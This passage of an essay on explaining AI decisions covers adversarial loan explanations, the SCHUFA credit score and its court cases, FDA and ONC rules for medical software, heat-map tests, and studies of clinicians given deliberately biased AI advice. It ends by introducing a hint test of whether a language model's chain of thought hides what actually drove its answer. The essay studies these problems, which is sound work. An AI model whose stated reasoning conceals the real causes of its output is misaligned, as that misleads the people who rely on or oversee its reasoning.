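*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many such failures to unstated choices, such as the reference point. On this view, two methods that disagree may each correctly answer a different question, as the same method did with two different reference applicants. This defends the methods, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives one ranking and isn't told which question it answers.

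### When the supplier and the recipient want different things

Whoever supplies a post-hoc explanation can manipulate it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that what a supplier can do without obvious manipulation is the larger problem.

Explanations may be given in cooperative or adversarial settings. A company developing a tool to detect skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want to find its mistakes, so they will look for the most revealing explanation. A bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation against it, so it would rather give her one that she cannot challenge.

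A complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so the bank has many explanations to choose from. It can pick the explanation method, its settings, the reference group and even the model, since many equally accurate models exist. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another. Each choice can be defensible by itself, so it is hard for a court to object to the one that suits the bank.

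An outside examiner would need to be able to submit cases to the model to check whether an explanation matches it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with that access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how the model treats different groups. They write that if society is unwilling to leave the bank any discretion, the remaining option is to forbid such models in favour of inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

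They are right that a test designed by the examiner is better evidence of discrimination than an explanation chosen by the bank, but the explanations can still help the examiner. CK complained that D&B's explanation did not fit the refusal, and an examiner who ignored explanations would never have found that breach. An explanation also commits the company to a claim that someone can later test. But even if a regulator prescribed the method and the reference group, the company would still choose the model.

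### Asking the model a precise question

Attributions can be meaningful despite these theorems. In the example with one input, income does account for +0.20 of the gap from the reference group. A US lender that has to name the factors behind a low score needs roughly this information. But it is an error to infer from it that a slightly higher income would help, or that the refusal was a mistake.

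Someone who wants to know what would happen if an input changed can rerun the model with the new value, as when checking a counterfactual. One extra query at $31,000 separates model A from model B. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how many queries an examiner needs to find out whether a model reacts to an input at all within a given range. If the examiner tests n random values, the chance of detecting a reaction is at least

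1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ Lδ)ⁿ

Here δ is how far the input may move, ε is the smallest change in the output that matters, and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. For δ = 5%, ε = 1% and L = 1, the bracket equals 0.6. Five queries then detect a reaction with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and the test never flags an input that the model ignores.

The number of queries needed grows very quickly when several inputs change together. With ten inputs, the same test needs roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. The guarantee also depends on knowing L, and a lender with a large neural network may not know how steep its model can be. If the output can jump sharply within a narrow range of incomes, a few random tests may miss the jump.

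A lender or a regulator can easily run 20,000 queries on a typical credit model. A refused applicant would need the kind of what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues propose to run any. A limited number of queries would cover a few questions about single inputs, such as whether correcting one late payment would have changed the result.

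## The SCHUFA credit score: a model built to be read

An applicant can answer her own what-if questions if the formula is short enough to work through on paper. In March 2026 SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, introduced a score of this kind. The score is the sum of the points for twelve criteria and ranges from 100 to 999. SCHUFA says that banks, telecommunications companies, shops and online retailers all use the same score, and that consumers see the same number as the companies for the first time.

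Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, explains that the new score replaces the base score, a percentage that SCHUFA showed to consumers. Companies used to receive separate scores for their own industries. An example in Blasek's (2025) conference slides has a base score of 99.62% and industry scores of 9955 for banks, 9947 for cooperative banks and 9988 for mail order. According to Blasek, the old scoring used more than 250 criteria. People who asked how it worked received a rough description, such as "logistic regression", but not the individual inputs and their weights.

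Logistic regression is a fairly simple method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. An expert who had the weights could have followed the calculation behind the old scores, though 250 criteria would have made it laborious. The old scores were therefore unreadable largely because SCHUFA kept the weights secret. Cutting the list to twelve criteria made the calculation short enough for consumers to do themselves, but they can do it only because SCHUFA also discloses the points.

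### Working out one person's score

According to Expatica, a guide for foreigners living in Germany, a clean payment record earns the most points, up to 264, which is more than a quarter of the maximum score. Profee's *SCHUFA 2026 update* lists up to 69 points for the age of the oldest bank contract. Other criteria include the time spent at the current address, recent enquiries about accounts and credit cards, and instalment loans taken out in the past twelve months.

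Suppose a customer has no payment defaults, an old bank account that earns her the full 69 points, and 382 points from her other ten criteria. She closes that account to avoid its fees, and her next-oldest account earns only 39 points. The 382 and the 39 are invented for this example.

| Criterion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No payment defaults | 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 39 |
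| Other ten criteria together | 382 | 382 |
| Score | 715 | 685 |

Her score fell by 30 points because the oldest account she now has is newer than the one before. That fully explains the fall, because the model only adds up points. The fall would be 30 points whatever she had scored on the other criteria. In the earlier examples from US lending, income and debt had a joint effect that Shapley values had to divide between them. This score has no joint effects to divide, but anyone who wants to rank her weaknesses must still decide whom to compare her with.

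Some events change several lines at once. A new instalment loan counts as a recent loan and may lengthen the remaining term of her debts, and applying for it may add an enquiry. She can still look up each change and add them together.

The customer may also be able to check that the score she calculated is the one the bank received. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a letter from October 2023 in which SCHUFA listed every score it had sent to companies about one man over the previous twelve months. If a similar letter showed that the bank had received a score of 685, the customer would know that her calculation was right. CK could not check what D&B told her in this way.

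### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for building models this way in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for a person to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. The old SCHUFA scores were a black box in at least the second sense.

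Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If a simple explanatory model agrees with the black box for 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the black box's result for the other 10%, and a reader who sees only the explanation cannot tell which applicants those are.

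She also worries about mistakes in the data. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, can use more than a hundred facts about a defendant. A typing error in one of them is hard to notice when nobody can see how it affects the result. Someone adding up twelve numbers is much more likely to spot a wrong one.

Rudin thinks a readable model will often be available because many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. A few if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS on records from Broward County in Florida. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. As a milder alternative, she would require organisations that introduce a black box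 to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

Her argument about agreement works well against explanations that imitate a model, such as LIME's simple local formula, but less well against counterfactual explanations, which can be exactly true even of a neural network. A true counterfactual can still leave out an important cause, such as the second lender's deduction for living in a particular district. A complete points table would include that deduction.

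### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

A readable model can also expose a mistake that accuracy tests would miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network. Another system learned readable rules from the same records, and one of those rules was that patients with asthma were at lower risk.

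Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send such patients home would have denied them the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. It had probably learned the same pattern, which they could have corrected, but they did not know what else it had learned. They had found the rule about asthma only because it appeared in a different model that people could read.

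Caruana and colleagues later returned to the data, which covered about 14,000 patients, with a model of the form

risk score = constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢ is a curve that shows how one factor, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a selected pair of factors, so the model can include some joint effects and a doctor can still inspect each one on a chart. The asthma pattern appeared again, but this time an expert could remove or redraw the asthma term and check the remaining terms for similar problems.

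The readable model gave up little or no accuracy. In 85.7% of random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did so in 84.6% of pairs. This measure would not have revealed the danger, because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same intensive care, so someone who knew medicine had to look at the asthma term and object.

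### What accuracy a readable model costs

Credit records and hospital charts are tabular data, meaning they fit into the columns of a spreadsheet. Several comparisons on such data have found that readable models lose little or no accuracy. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Joanna Radin, 2019) describes a 2018 competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan repayment and then explain it. Rudin's team found a difference of less than 1% in accuracy between neural networks and conventional statistical models, so it submitted a readable model instead. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of readable additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

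Even a small loss of accuracy can matter at scale. If a complex model classifies one more applicant in every hundred correctly, a lender with 100,000 applicants makes 1,000 fewer mistakes, some of them refusals of people who would have repaid. The additive models in these studies are also more flexible than a short points table because they can fit a detailed curve to every input, so their good performance does not show that twelve criteria are enough.

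SCHUFA says it changed its score partly because the previous generation dated from 2016, and people have since taken out more very small loans and used comparison websites more. It also wanted a score that consumers could follow. A short model designed for today's borrowers might predict better than a long one designed for those of 2016, but that would not show how much accuracy is lost by keeping the model readable. To measure that loss, SCHUFA would have to train a more complex model on the same recent records and compare the two.

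Images are harder because a pixel means nothing by itself. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to predict features that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then to identify the species from those features alone. The best version misidentified about 20% of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. The same approach graded arthritis on knee X-rays slightly more accurately than an ordinary network did. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to text and reports results competitive with those of ordinary models.

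These figures understate the drawbacks of readable image and text models. Somebody has to choose the features and provide labels or another way to recognise them, and only the last step, from features to prediction, is readable. If the network labels a bird's wing as red, a user can see how that label affected the choice of species but not why the network applied it. A points table for credit has no such hidden first step, provided that the agency's records are right.

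### Complaints about the new score

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, analyses cases that consumers brought to local advice centres between March and May 2026. The centres recorded especially striking cases, so the report cannot show how common the problems are. It does show what a published calculation leaves people asking.

One man had more than €300,000 in available money and no debts, yet he scored 695. Expatica's list of criteria covers accounts, debts, enquiries and addresses, but not savings. He could therefore explain his score and still reasonably think it misjudged him. Others lost points for switching to a cheaper bank or moving house, and one consumer in Hesse asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?"

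Another person complained that the old system had raised his rating and the new one had sharply lowered it a day later. The points table explains his current score, but it can't explain how the switch changed the scores of people like him, because that would also require the old formula. SCHUFA had warned that the old and new scores were not directly comparable.

Some consumers asked SCHUFA about their own cases and received only general remarks, or no answer. One man wanted to correct the length of time SCHUFA had recorded him as living at his address. The short formula had made this suspect input visible, but SCHUFA would change it only if he paid for an official certificate, and it did not tell him where it had got the figure.

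In a parliamentary question published with the German government's May 2026 reply (Bundestag, 2026), members of the Bundestag argued that the new model keeps people dependent on assessments that are hard to follow. The model's arithmetic is easy to follow, but the criticism better describes how the consumers in these cases experienced SCHUFA's answers.

Many people may never do the arithmetic. Data from the comparison website Verivox, reported by Fiedler (2026), suggest that many consumers did not use their older right to a free copy of their data, which then came by post. SCHUFA launched an online account in December 2025, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*, but Fiedler leaves open whether digital access will lead more people to look. Consumer groups and journalists can protect these people by examining the published formula, but only the person concerned is likely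 to notice a wrong address in their own data.

### What SCHUFA had to explain about its old scores

The new score came too late for people who had asked about the old ones. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest civil court, decided four such cases. In the one that Pfitzer describes (I ZR 227/25), SCHUFA had sent a man a letter in October 2023 with a table of scores. The table included a rating from "++" to "--" for each type of data about him, such as past payment problems. His estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries from the same bank, and SCHUFA did not explain why in the letter.

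The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that most strongly influenced a man's score and to explain how meaningful the score was. The Federal Court of Justice set this order aside and sent the case back. It found the phrases "most strongly" and "meaningfulness" too vague for an order, and it will let the man reword his claims. More importantly, the Dresden judges had not established that a score had affected him.

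Following the EU ruling of 2023, the federal judges accepted that SCHUFA makes an automated decision as soon as it calculates a score. But a person can demand an explanation of the calculation only if a company relied heavily on the score in a decision about a contract. SCHUFA says it never sent any company the man's base score of 20.22%, the most prominent number in his letter. If the Dresden court finds this is true, he has no right to an explanation of that score.

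The judges made it much easier to prove the necessary link between score and decision. A person has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable contract decision followed at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Several higher regional courts had demanded more proof. The judges said that banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, which SCHUFA could cite, does not show how much weight the score carries in practice. A few months earlier, Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof had also required an actual decision. The German presumption gives a refused customer a realistic way to prove one.

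Once the right applies, a letter like the one from 2023 is not enough. SCHUFA must explain how it reaches ratings such as "++", how it weights the types of data, and why scores differ when the gap is wide and puzzling. The limits on formulas and trade secrets that the CJEU set in CK's case also apply here. Nicolas (2026) notes in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the Dresden court must still decide the exact level of detail. The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden had taken a similar view in the case of a refused borrower with an unexplained score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

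Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but criticises the court for making people wait for an explanation until they have been refused a loan or a flat. In her view, this turns a right to understand and control the use of one's data into a way to limit damage afterwards. The court's position has fair support in the text of the GDPR, which requires the logic to be explained chiefly for automated decisions with serious effects. But Hubrig is right that waiting causes practical problems, because an error is much easier to correct before an application than after a refusal.

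The new score removes this obstacle for anyone who can look up their points without first being refused. Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, has also applied since 20 November 2026. vzbv expects it to improve transparency and strengthen the rules on what data credit agencies may use, but asks whether it will reliably cover every external credit score.

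### What the points table leaves unexplained

That question became more pressing in September 2026, when the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported on further SCHUFA scores that consumers do not see. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) calls them "invisible". If a lender relies on one of these, a customer who correctly works out her 685 points has a clear explanation of a score the lender did not use, which puts her close to CK's position.

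Even when the visible score is the one used, the table doesn't include reasons for its weights. A short stay at an address may be correlated with missed payments in SCHUFA's records, but asthma was also correlated with survival in the hospital records. To judge whether the weight makes sense, someone would have to examine what happened to past borrowers and look for other causes. PPC Land's *SCHUFA faces injunction over shadow database on 69 million consumers* reports that SCHUFA keeps archived records partly to develop scores and check their quality. Those records are about millions of other people, so a consumer cannot inspect them. The Federal Court of Justice also held that the GDPR's right of access does not extend to information about a scoring model's scientific reliability.

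The weights can also matter for discrimination. According to Biallo (2026), SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name are not among its criteria. But a 22-year-old complained to an advice centre that he lost points for short contracts and a short time at his address. Both are normal at his age, and no 22-year-old can have held a credit card for fifteen years. The published criteria make this indirect effect of age easy to see, whereas the invented lender could hide its deduction for living in a particular district. Checking whether young people with short histories default more often, and whether the deduction is the right size, would require the repayment records.

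Finally, the customer does not know how the lender used the score. SCHUFA itself points out that banks use other data as well, and the customer's income or the size of the loan may have mattered more. Each lender can also set its own minimum score. The woman who closed her old account knows that this lowered her score by exactly 30 points, but unless the bank explains its part of the decision, she cannot tell whether a score of 715 would have got her the loan.

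## Medical AI: explanations a clinician has to check

A hospital patient usually depends on a doctor or nurse to question a model's recommendations, whereas a consumer with SCHUFA's points table can check her own score. US law relies on this role for clinicians and can exempt software from regulation as a medical device if it lets a health professional judge its advice independently. The quality of the software's explanations may therefore determine whether anyone outside the company examines it.

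### The test for staying outside device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much of the software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency applies the exemption. The software must meet four criteria:

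- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or monitors, or patterns in such signals.
- It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, single laboratory results or treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

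The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions that were not in the statute. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It kept the requirement that clinicians be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation.

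Whether the FDA regulates a piece of medical software can depend on how urgent the situation is. The agency does not intend to regulate a tool that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does regulate the same tool if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. People tend to over-rely on automated suggestions (automation bias), and a doctor in a hurry has less time to resist this tendency. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore regulated as a device even if it comes with a good explanation. The National Law Review notes that many situations in health care could count as time-critical.

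### What the FDA wants the professional to see

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, and why those data are relevant. They should also describe in plain language how they built the algorithm, which data they relied on, and how the algorithm performed in clinical studies. The software should show the relevant facts about the individual patient and anything that might make the advice unreliable, such as a missing test result. The FDA recommends these disclosures even if the software is complex or proprietary, though a developer that prefers to keep its methods secret can accept regulation instead.

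The FDA treats the software in one of its examples as a device, even though it looks fairly transparent, because the doctor gets too little information to check its recommendations. The software reads a patient's medical record, including the written report of her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, labels its purpose clearly and expects the doctor to have enough time to think. But the doctor can't tell exactly which information the software considers or which key variables influenced the recommendation. The doctor also isn't told whether the developer tested the software on separate data, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity.

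The last of these omissions resembles a refused borrower's missing list of reasons. But US lenders must state the factors they actually scored, while the FDA's guidance includes no test of whether the variables on the screen drove the recommendation. The guidance mentions usability testing, which can show that doctors understand an explanation but not that the explanation is true. A developer that shows three medically plausible Shapley values could fairly argue that it meets the criterion. If the developer concludes that its software is exempt, it does not have to submit the software to the FDA before selling it, so the doctor may be the first outsider able to notice a problem.

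Software that reads scans cannot use this exemption because it fails the first criterion. The heat maps that developers lay over scans therefore do not exempt a product from regulation, although they may help its users.

### The end of federal model cards

Hospitals can also get information about the predictive tools in their record systems, but a federal requirement to provide it is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards for certified health-record software. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). This "model card" covers the tool's developer, funder, intended patients, training data, known risks, performance and maintenance plans.

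ONC published a rule on 28 October 2026 that removes the requirement for model cards. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Developers will also no longer have to manage the tools' risks as a condition of certification (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it kept its plan to abolish the model cards.

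ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the change. Some argued that the cards were meant for the hospital staff who buy and monitor software. This is a good answer to the point about clinicians, because a purchasing committee can use a card to reject a tool that was never tested on patients like the hospital's own, even if no clinician reads it.

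Developers who rely on the FDA exemption still have to enable independent review, and the FDA recommends showing much of the same information. Nonalgorithmic therefore slightly overstates the case when it concludes that the discrimination rule will be the only federal minimum standard for tools outside the FDA's review. But the FDA's list does not include who paid for the tool or how the developer will maintain it.

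A model card also could not explain an individual result. A nurse might learn from it that a sepsis tool performs poorly in patients with kidney disease, but she could not learn why the tool had flagged her patient.

### How a heat map is computed

For scans, developers often try to explain individual results with a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, or slope, of the output. If a network gives a chest X-ray a pneumonia score s, the heat at pixel x is

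heat(x) = | ∂s ÷ ∂x |

A pixel's slope is how quickly the score would change if that pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The software works backwards from the score through the layers, multiplying the slopes along the way, and obtains the slope for every pixel in a single pass, without having to alter thousands of pixels one by one.

Maps made in this way are often speckled and hard to read. A popular alternative, Grad-CAM, uses the later layers of the network, which contain grids that record how strongly certain learned patterns appear in each area of the scan. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight w, equal to the average slope of the score across that grid's cells. It then adds up the weighted grids A and replaces negative totals with zero:

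heat = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Suppose a tiny network divides an X-ray into quarters and looks for two patterns. Pattern 1 has a weight of 2 and raises the pneumonia score, while pattern 2 has a weight of −1 and lowers it.

| Area of the X-ray | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Weighted total | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Upper right | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Lower left | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
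| Lower right | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The software stretches the four values to the size of the X-ray and colours the upper right most brightly. The lower left stays blank, although it contained the strongest evidence against pneumonia, so a doctor could easily think the network had ignored it. She also can't tell what the network responded to in the bright area, which could have been cloudy lung tissue, a rib or a breathing tube.

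### Tests that undermined heat maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting near the output. This destroys what the network learned about the images, so a map that reflects how the network reaches its output should change too.

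When the researchers randomised the network's upper layers, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely did. Maps from the latter two mostly traced the outlines of objects, much as an untrained edge filter does. A person who sees a neat outline of a bird would naturally think that the network had recognised the bird. Passing this test does not prove that a map is faithful, but a method that fails it badly should not be used to explain a diagnosis.

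*Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared the areas highlighted by seven saliency methods with those that radiologists had marked as diseased. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but all seven methods located disease significantly less well than a human benchmark. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of that benchmark on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

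This result is hard to interpret. A map may miss the diseased area because the method is poor, or because the network based its answer on something else. In the second case the map would be faithful, and its disagreement with the radiologists would be its most useful feature.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that networks trained to detect COVID-19 in X-rays relied on shortcuts (*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, 2021). The networks seemed very accurate on X-rays from the sources used in training but did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Images of patients with and without COVID-19 had often come from different collections, so a network could score well by recognising the collection. Heat maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the images, and a second technique, which altered images to change the networks' answers, also pointed to features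 unrelated to disease. The maps were useful here because researchers examined many of them while looking for a fault. A doctor who sees one map during a busy shift is much less able to spot such a fault.

### When the AI is biased

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians catch a model's errors. Between April 2022 and January 2023, the study recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant was asked to read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and estimate how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

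Two of the nine cases came without AI, to measure the participants' own accuracy. Six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The biased model relied on irrelevant facts, for example by rating pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The remaining case came with the opinion of an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

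Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell from there.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard model helped it, and heat maps did not reliably prevent this harm. They reduced the loss by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). That range includes a useful benefit, but even at the top of it, clinicians would have done about four points worse with the biased model than with no AI.

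The biased model's heat maps could highlight parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. To benefit from this clue, participants would have had to notice it, conclude that the prediction was unreliable, and then diagnose the patient without it. An explanation can therefore be faithful enough to reveal a model's mistake and still not help the person reading it.

This counts against the idea behind the FDA's fourth criterion, that a professional who can see the basis for a recommendation will not rely too heavily on it. But it does not test the criterion directly, because participants did not receive the training data and study results that the FDA recommends showing. A warning that the model had performed poorly in patients over 80 might have helped more than any heat map. Participants were also answering a survey, with no real patient to examine or colleague to consult.

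### Other studies of doctors and explanations

Other studies have also found that heat maps add little accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Only the improvement from the prediction was significant.

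Doctors may still like the maps. In a survey covered by the same review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations as easy to understand and trustworthy. The survey measured plausibility, and trust helps only if clinicians also lose it when the model is wrong. In another of the studies, 118 participants who were not medical experts found counterfactual explanations more understandable and satisfying than LIME or a method that traces the output back to individual pixels, but this does not establish that doctors would catch more errors with them.

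*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* offers weak evidence that explanations help people who use software to identify genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the software was wrong, participants' confidence fell by an average of 0.154 if they saw an explanation and 0.056 if they saw only the prediction. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without one. Both differences favor explanations, but the margins of error were large, and some participants still switched from a correct answer to the software's wrong one.

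*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a positive result, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that makes people more willing to follow advice will always appear helpful in such a study, even though it might make them just as willing to follow bad advice.

A stricter approach is to keep the advice the same and falsify the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases. Clinicians saw a recommended insulin dose with reasons in which the patient's data and the effect of each item on the dose had been randomly mismatched, and they were not told. If doctors are as confident with scrambled reasons as with real ones, their confidence doesn't depend on what the reasons say. Ten cases are too few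 to settle that, but larger trials could copy the design.

Language models can give their reasons in prose, which a doctor can dispute more easily than a heatmap. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases with written advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. They scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, although all 44 had been trained to evaluate AI output critically.

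Both groups received written advice, so the trial does not show whether the reasons made the errors more or less persuasive. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* has a similar limitation. Its 50 US physicians planned the care of a patient with chest pain and could revise their plans after consulting an AI system. Comparing the plans before and after shows the effect of the whole consultation, but not the separate effect of the reasons. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers would need to give some doctors the answer alone and others the same answer with reasons, and make some of the answers wrong.

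### Validation instead of explanation

*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues against requiring explanations for individual medical decisions. A heat map shows where a model responded but not whether it responded for a good reason. Doctors have to judge that themselves, and they tend to assume the model responded to what they would have looked for. The map can then make them more confident in the prediction without giving them real evidence that it is right.

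Ghassemi and colleagues would rather see thorough testing on varied patients in different places. Medicine already accepts treatments on this basis. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because studies had established that it was safe and effective. Ghassemi and colleagues still think explanations can help developers and auditors find faults, as explanations did with the COVID-19 networks.

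The usual objection to relying on validation is that it describes a group, while a doctor treats one person. Suppose a model is right for 9,500 of 10,000 test patients, but wrong for 100 of the 200 who have a rare lung disease. Its accuracy is 95% overall but only 50% for patients with that disease. Testers can report accuracy separately for the disease if they know it matters and have enough cases, but they cannot do so for every combination of age, illness and medication. Some patients will always be unlike anyone in the test.

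The reply shows that validation is incomplete, but not that current explanations provide what is missing. A doctor can't tell from a heat map that her patient is one of the 200. She might be able to tell from the more modest facts on the FDA's list, such as which patients the developer tested the model on, how performance varied between groups, and which of this patient's data are missing. She can also check these against the medical record without understanding the network. For now, the evidence favours requiring validation and this information before requiring heat maps. But a patient who wants to contest a decision still needs to know what counted against her, and average accuracy doesn't show that.

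Validation also has to continue after a hospital starts using a model, because patients and treatments change. One simple method is to record how often people overrule the model. Nonalgorithmic gives figures from a Medicare pilot that uses AI to review requests for treatment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the figures through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 22 of every 38, which raised the total to 84%. The people running the pilot can use this result to decide where to look for errors, but it isn't an error rate, because a cautious system may pass doubtful requests to a person on purpose.

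From 28 December, certification will no longer require developers to manage the risks of the predictive tools in health records. Hospitals can still write the 31 source attributes into their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for an update whenever the model changes. A large hospital with its own AI committee may well be able to do this, but a small one may lack both the staff to check the answers and the bargaining power to insist on them.

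## Language models that write out their reasoning

A hospital that can't find out how a vendor built its language model can still ask the model why it recommended a treatment and get a fluent reply. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because a language model produces its output one small piece at a time, computing each piece from everything before it, including its own earlier words. Suppose a bank asks a model to apply the small lender's rule from earlier, which gave one applicant a score of 300 + 80 − 150. If the model first writes "300 + 80 = 380", it can use the 380 in the next step instead of working out the whole sum at once.

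Developers train "reasoning models" to write a long working text before the reply the user reads. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, this helps GPT-5.5 plan, compare alternatives and solve problems with many steps.

A chain of thought closely resembles the reasoning path a regulator wants. It is about one person, moves from the facts to the decision in ordinary words, and is written before the decision. But the model can also use the whole application while it writes, so a fact can affect the answer directly without appearing in the reasoning. An unmentioned fact can also affect the reasoning itself, as the janitor's ethnicity may have affected the paragraph about his salary.

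### How the hint test works

Nobody has a list of the true causes of a model's answer to compare with its chain of thought. Researchers get around this by adding a cause of their own:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask the same question with a hint that suggests a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
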